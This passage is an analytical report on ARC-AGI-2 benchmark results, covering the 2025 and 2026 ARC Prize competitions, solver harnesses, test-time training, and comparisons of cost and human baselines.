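ARC Prize agrees with the first half of that reply and describes the harnesses it has seen as "domain-specific", meaning designed around one kind of problem. For example, Pang's library came from 1,000 ARC puzzles, and Berman's scoring counts correct cells in a grid. Symbolica makes the same criticism of most harnesses and says moving them to other reasoning tasks is often difficult or ineffective.

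The ARC scores can't establish the second half of Poetiq's claim, because they measure the solver and not the system behind it. Poetiq's success with models from several companies shows only that the harness can use different models, since the puzzles were the same each time, although TechTalks treats it as evidence that the approach generalises. Poetiq would need results on other kinds of problems to support its claim, and in December TechTalks still described that work as planned.

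The refinement loop can also be used on tasks other than puzzles. ARC Prize points to GEPA and DSPy, two software tools that can improve a model's reliability on many tasks, provided something can check the results. Developers can often check code by running tests. Legal arguments and business plans are harder to judge, and a loop that relies on unreliable feedback may make an answer worse.

ARC Prize expects AI companies to build general forms of refinement into their own systems, so customers would get the benefit without a separate harness. Within a week of that prediction, GPT-5.2 Thinking nearly matched Poetiq's verified score at a sixteenth of the cost. That result could equally come from better training or from refinement inside OpenAI's system.

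## The 2025 competition and the distance to 85%

The ARC Prize 2025 competition closed on 3 November, after 1,455 teams had submitted 15,154 entries. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, two NVIDIA researchers who competed as NVARC, won with 24.03% on the private set. That was 61 points short of the 85% required for the grand prize, so ARC Prize paid only the smaller prizes for the five best scores. It lists the cost of all five entries as $0.20 per task.

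| Place | Team | Private set | Tasks solved, of 120 | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% | 28.8 | $25,000 |
| 2 | the ARChitects | 16.53% | 19.8 | $10,000 |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% | 15.2 | $5,000 |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% | 8.0 | $5,000 |
| 5 | G. Barbadillo | 6.53% | 7.8 | $5,000 |

Fourth and fifth place are a sixth of a task apart, so their order is not meaningful. NVARC's lead of nine tasks is more meaningful, though luck may account for part of it. In a summary of its interviews with the winners, ARC Prize also gives MindsAI a score of 15.42%, which is probably the team's semi-private score from the live ranking.

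### How NVARC worked

NVARC used a language model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model this size takes up about 8 GB and fits on one of the competition's four processors.

The team trained the model in two stages. Before the competition run, they trained it on a large number of synthetic puzzles they had generated in the ARC format. The public training set is small for a neural network, and the synthetic puzzles gave the model far more rules to practise on.

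The second stage, test-time training, took place during the run. For each hidden task, the system trained the model a little further on that task's examples before asking for an answer. Two to five examples are very few to train on, so systems of this kind create more by rotating or mirroring the grids and swapping the colours. In the 2-by-2 puzzle described earlier, the coloured cell is in the left column in all three examples. Rotated copies would also put it in the right column, making the model less likely to learn a false rule about the left side.

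ARC Prize also counts test-time training as a refinement loop. Test-time training updates the model's parameters, while Berman's and Pang's harnesses revise only a written rule.

Most of these methods were not new. NVARC built on the ARChitects' winning system from the 2024 competition and added components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that repeatedly revises its answer. The ARChitects finished second after switching to a model that fills in the hidden cells of a grid over several passes. MindsAI also relied on test-time training.

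NVIDIA reported that NVARC's model had outperformed "far larger, more expensive models" on the benchmark. It did outperform several, including GPT-5.1, which scored 17.6% at six times the cost per task. Pang's harness reached 26.0% at twenty times NVARC's cost. But by the time ARC Prize announced the winners on 5 December, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had both scored higher than NVARC. The commercial models are general-purpose systems, while NVARC's was trained only to solve ARC puzzles.

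### The gap in accuracy and the gap in cost

NVARC would have had to solve 73 more tasks to reach 85%. The best systems on the semi-private set were about half as far away. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%, which was 31 points or 37 tasks short, and Poetiq's harness was level with it. NVARC was tested on a different set of tasks, but the Foundation matched the sets closely for difficulty, so differences between the sets can explain very little of the 30-point gap between NVARC and GPT-5.2 Pro.

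Poetiq's harness cost $30.57 per task, about 150 times as much as NVARC. The competition's $50 computing budget would have covered one task out of 240. A week after the winners' announcement, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, still nine or ten times NVARC's cost. At that price, $50 would have covered 26 tasks.

These ratios are rough because the costs cover different things. NVARC's $0.20 is the value of the hardware during the final run. It excludes the cost of generating the synthetic puzzles and training on them, which the competition did not limit. A commercial model's cost is a retail price, which also has to recover the company's spending on training. Including puzzle generation and training would probably make NVARC look less cheap, but its cost per puzzle would then depend on how many puzzles that spending was spread over.

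Entries ran without internet access, so a commercial model available only online could not have won the grand prize, even with a score of 85%. To compete, the company that owned it would have had to submit the model itself, release it as open source and fit it onto four modest processors. Teams could still use commercial models before their entries ran, for example to help write their code.

### Whether any system passed the average person

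ARC Prize's human score of 100% means that people solved every task as a group, with at least two people solving each one. The score is 100% by design, because the Foundation kept only tasks that met this condition. A task that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify. For the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize had results from two individuals, who scored 97% and 98%. The published averages for individuals on ARC-AGI-2 vary, but all are far lower.

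ARC Prize gives a figure of 60%, and the forum post discussed earlier gives 53% or less for the semi-private tasks. There is also a published average of 66%.

These averages depend heavily on how many people tried each task, which ARC Prize's technical report puts at between two and ten for the benchmark as a whole. If 4.8 people solved a typical task, as in the forum post's calculation, an average of 60% implies that eight people tried it, and 66% implies about seven. The three averages may therefore differ partly because they cover different tasks and partly because they define an attempt differently, such as whether looking at a puzzle and skipping it counts as a failure.

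The table shows how the main claims fare against each average.

| System | Score | Set | Above 53%? | Above 60%? | Above 66%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 61% | Public, self-reported | Yes | Barely | No |
| The same harness, tested by ARC Prize | 54% | Semi-private | Barely | No | No |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 54.2% | Semi-private | Barely | No | No |
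| Poetiq with GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 75% | Public, self-reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Land, February 2026 | 72.9% | Semi-private | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence does not support Poetiq's November claim to have beaten the human average. The claim rests on a one-point lead over the 60% figure on public tasks, and the harness scored well below 60% when ARC Prize tested it. GPT-5.2 Pro leads the lowest human average by only about one task, so the most anyone can say is that it matched that average.

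The December claim is probably true, since even the 68% estimated earlier for the semi-private set would be above all three averages. Land's February result was verified. It is about three standard errors above 60% and somewhat less than two above 66%.

Passing the average person was a much easier target than the grand prize, since even the highest of the three human averages is 19 points below the required 85%.

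### How the gap closed in 2026

Commercial models came close to 85% within three months of the 2025 results. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% in February 2026, which is about half a task short of the threshold on a set of 120 tasks. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% in March.

Harnesses scored even higher. The same list, from April, shows Imbue's harness at 95.1% with Gemini 3.1 and a system from Confluence Lab at 97.9%. The Imbue figure comes from the company's own blog, so it deserves less weight than a verified score.

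Better models had closed most of the distance to 85% by that spring. Deep Think came within a point of it without a harness, and Claude Opus 4.6 alone was six points short in Symbolica's tests on the public set. The Decoder called the first two ARC benchmarks "effectively saturated" at the time and gave most of the credit to the software around the models, but that seems to overstate the harnesses' contribution.

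The competition took longer to reach 85%. The 2026 round opened on 25 March with the same rules on internet access and open-source release as before (ARC Prize, 2026). According to *ARC Prize 2026*, a report by Faisal (2026) for the technology news site Paktechstan, the Foundation announced on 4 December that four teams had passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second.

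Chen's score corresponds to 109.5 tasks, about 81 more than NVARC solved a year earlier. It is more than two standard errors above 85%, so a lucky set of puzzles probably doesn't explain why it passed the threshold. Faisal counts 8,466 teams in 2026, nearly six times the 2025 number, but this total includes a second competition on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles.

EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. In 2025, the grand prize was $700,000 for up to five teams that reached 85%. Because 2026 was the last year of official competition on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize promised in its March terms to give the grand prize to the top scorer, so Chen could have won it with a score below 85%. First place was worth $425,000, subject to an open-source release, an interview and an unexplained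 condition about "solution type".

Reaching the threshold earned a separate bonus, but accounts of it conflict. The March terms offered $200,000 to the first eligible solution to reach 85%. Faisal reports that the four teams shared $150,000, so either the Foundation changed the terms during the year or one of the figures is wrong. Faisal puts Chen's total winnings at roughly $450,000, including any paper award. First prize plus a quarter of $150,000 would be $462,500, which is close to that total.

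### Engineering or new ideas

When ARC Prize announced the 2025 results, it judged that the accuracy gap to the grand prize was "primarily bottlenecked by engineering" and the efficiency gap was "bottlenecked by science and ideas". It reasoned that AI can reliably automate a kind of task without new science if the underlying model knows enough about the subject and something can check the answers. ARC puzzles meet both conditions, so more training and search should raise the score, but doing the same work for $0.20 a task would take a different method.

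The first half of this judgement has held up well. Deep Think gained almost 40 points in three months, and the harnesses that passed 85% used the same general approach as those of 2025. Google and OpenAI do not disclose everything they change between models, so an unpublished idea or training on more ARC-like puzzles may have contributed. Such training would count as engineering, but it would make the scores a poorer guide to how well the models handle unfamiliar problems.

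The second half is harder to assess. Costs fell quickly without any obvious scientific breakthrough, as with GPT-5.2 Thinking. But its $1.90 per task is still far above $0.20, and the most striking gains among low-cost systems came from unusual designs. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters, less than 1/500 the size of NVARC's model, and scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the competition's top paper award of $50,000, twice what NVARC received for the top score. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard in 2026.

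AlexNot, the system presented in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce a task's examples, guided by built-in detectors for basic patterns. It solved 16 tasks in the public evaluation set (13.33%) at a stated cost of $0.000035 per task.

Case and Danger describe this as comparable to the top three private scores of 2025 and more than 5,000 times cheaper. Both comparisons somewhat favor AlexNot. Developers can study the public tasks while they build a system, which the 2025 entrants could not do with the private set. The cost figure also covers only processor time. AlexNot needs just under five minutes on the competition's hardware for all 240 hidden tasks. At the 2025 valuation of $50 for 12 hours, that time costs about $0.35, making AlexNot roughly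 140 times cheaper than NVARC.

Even so, a 140-fold saving is large, and it came from a different method, as ARC Prize had predicted. AlexNot's obvious limitation is its low accuracy. Case and Danger scored higher by running it alongside NVARC's published system, reaching 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's private score, although the two results probably come from different sets of tasks.

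Chen's entry is the most important test of the claim about efficiency, but the outcome depends on how the system works and what it cost per task, and Faisal reports neither. ARC Prize's March terms had left the hardware limit for a later announcement. If the limit stayed near $50 and Chen mainly scaled up NVARC's recipe, with more synthetic puzzles and a better open model to start from, then engineering closed the efficiency gap as well. A new method would support the Foundation's view, while a much larger computing budget would mean that part of the gap remains. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can check.
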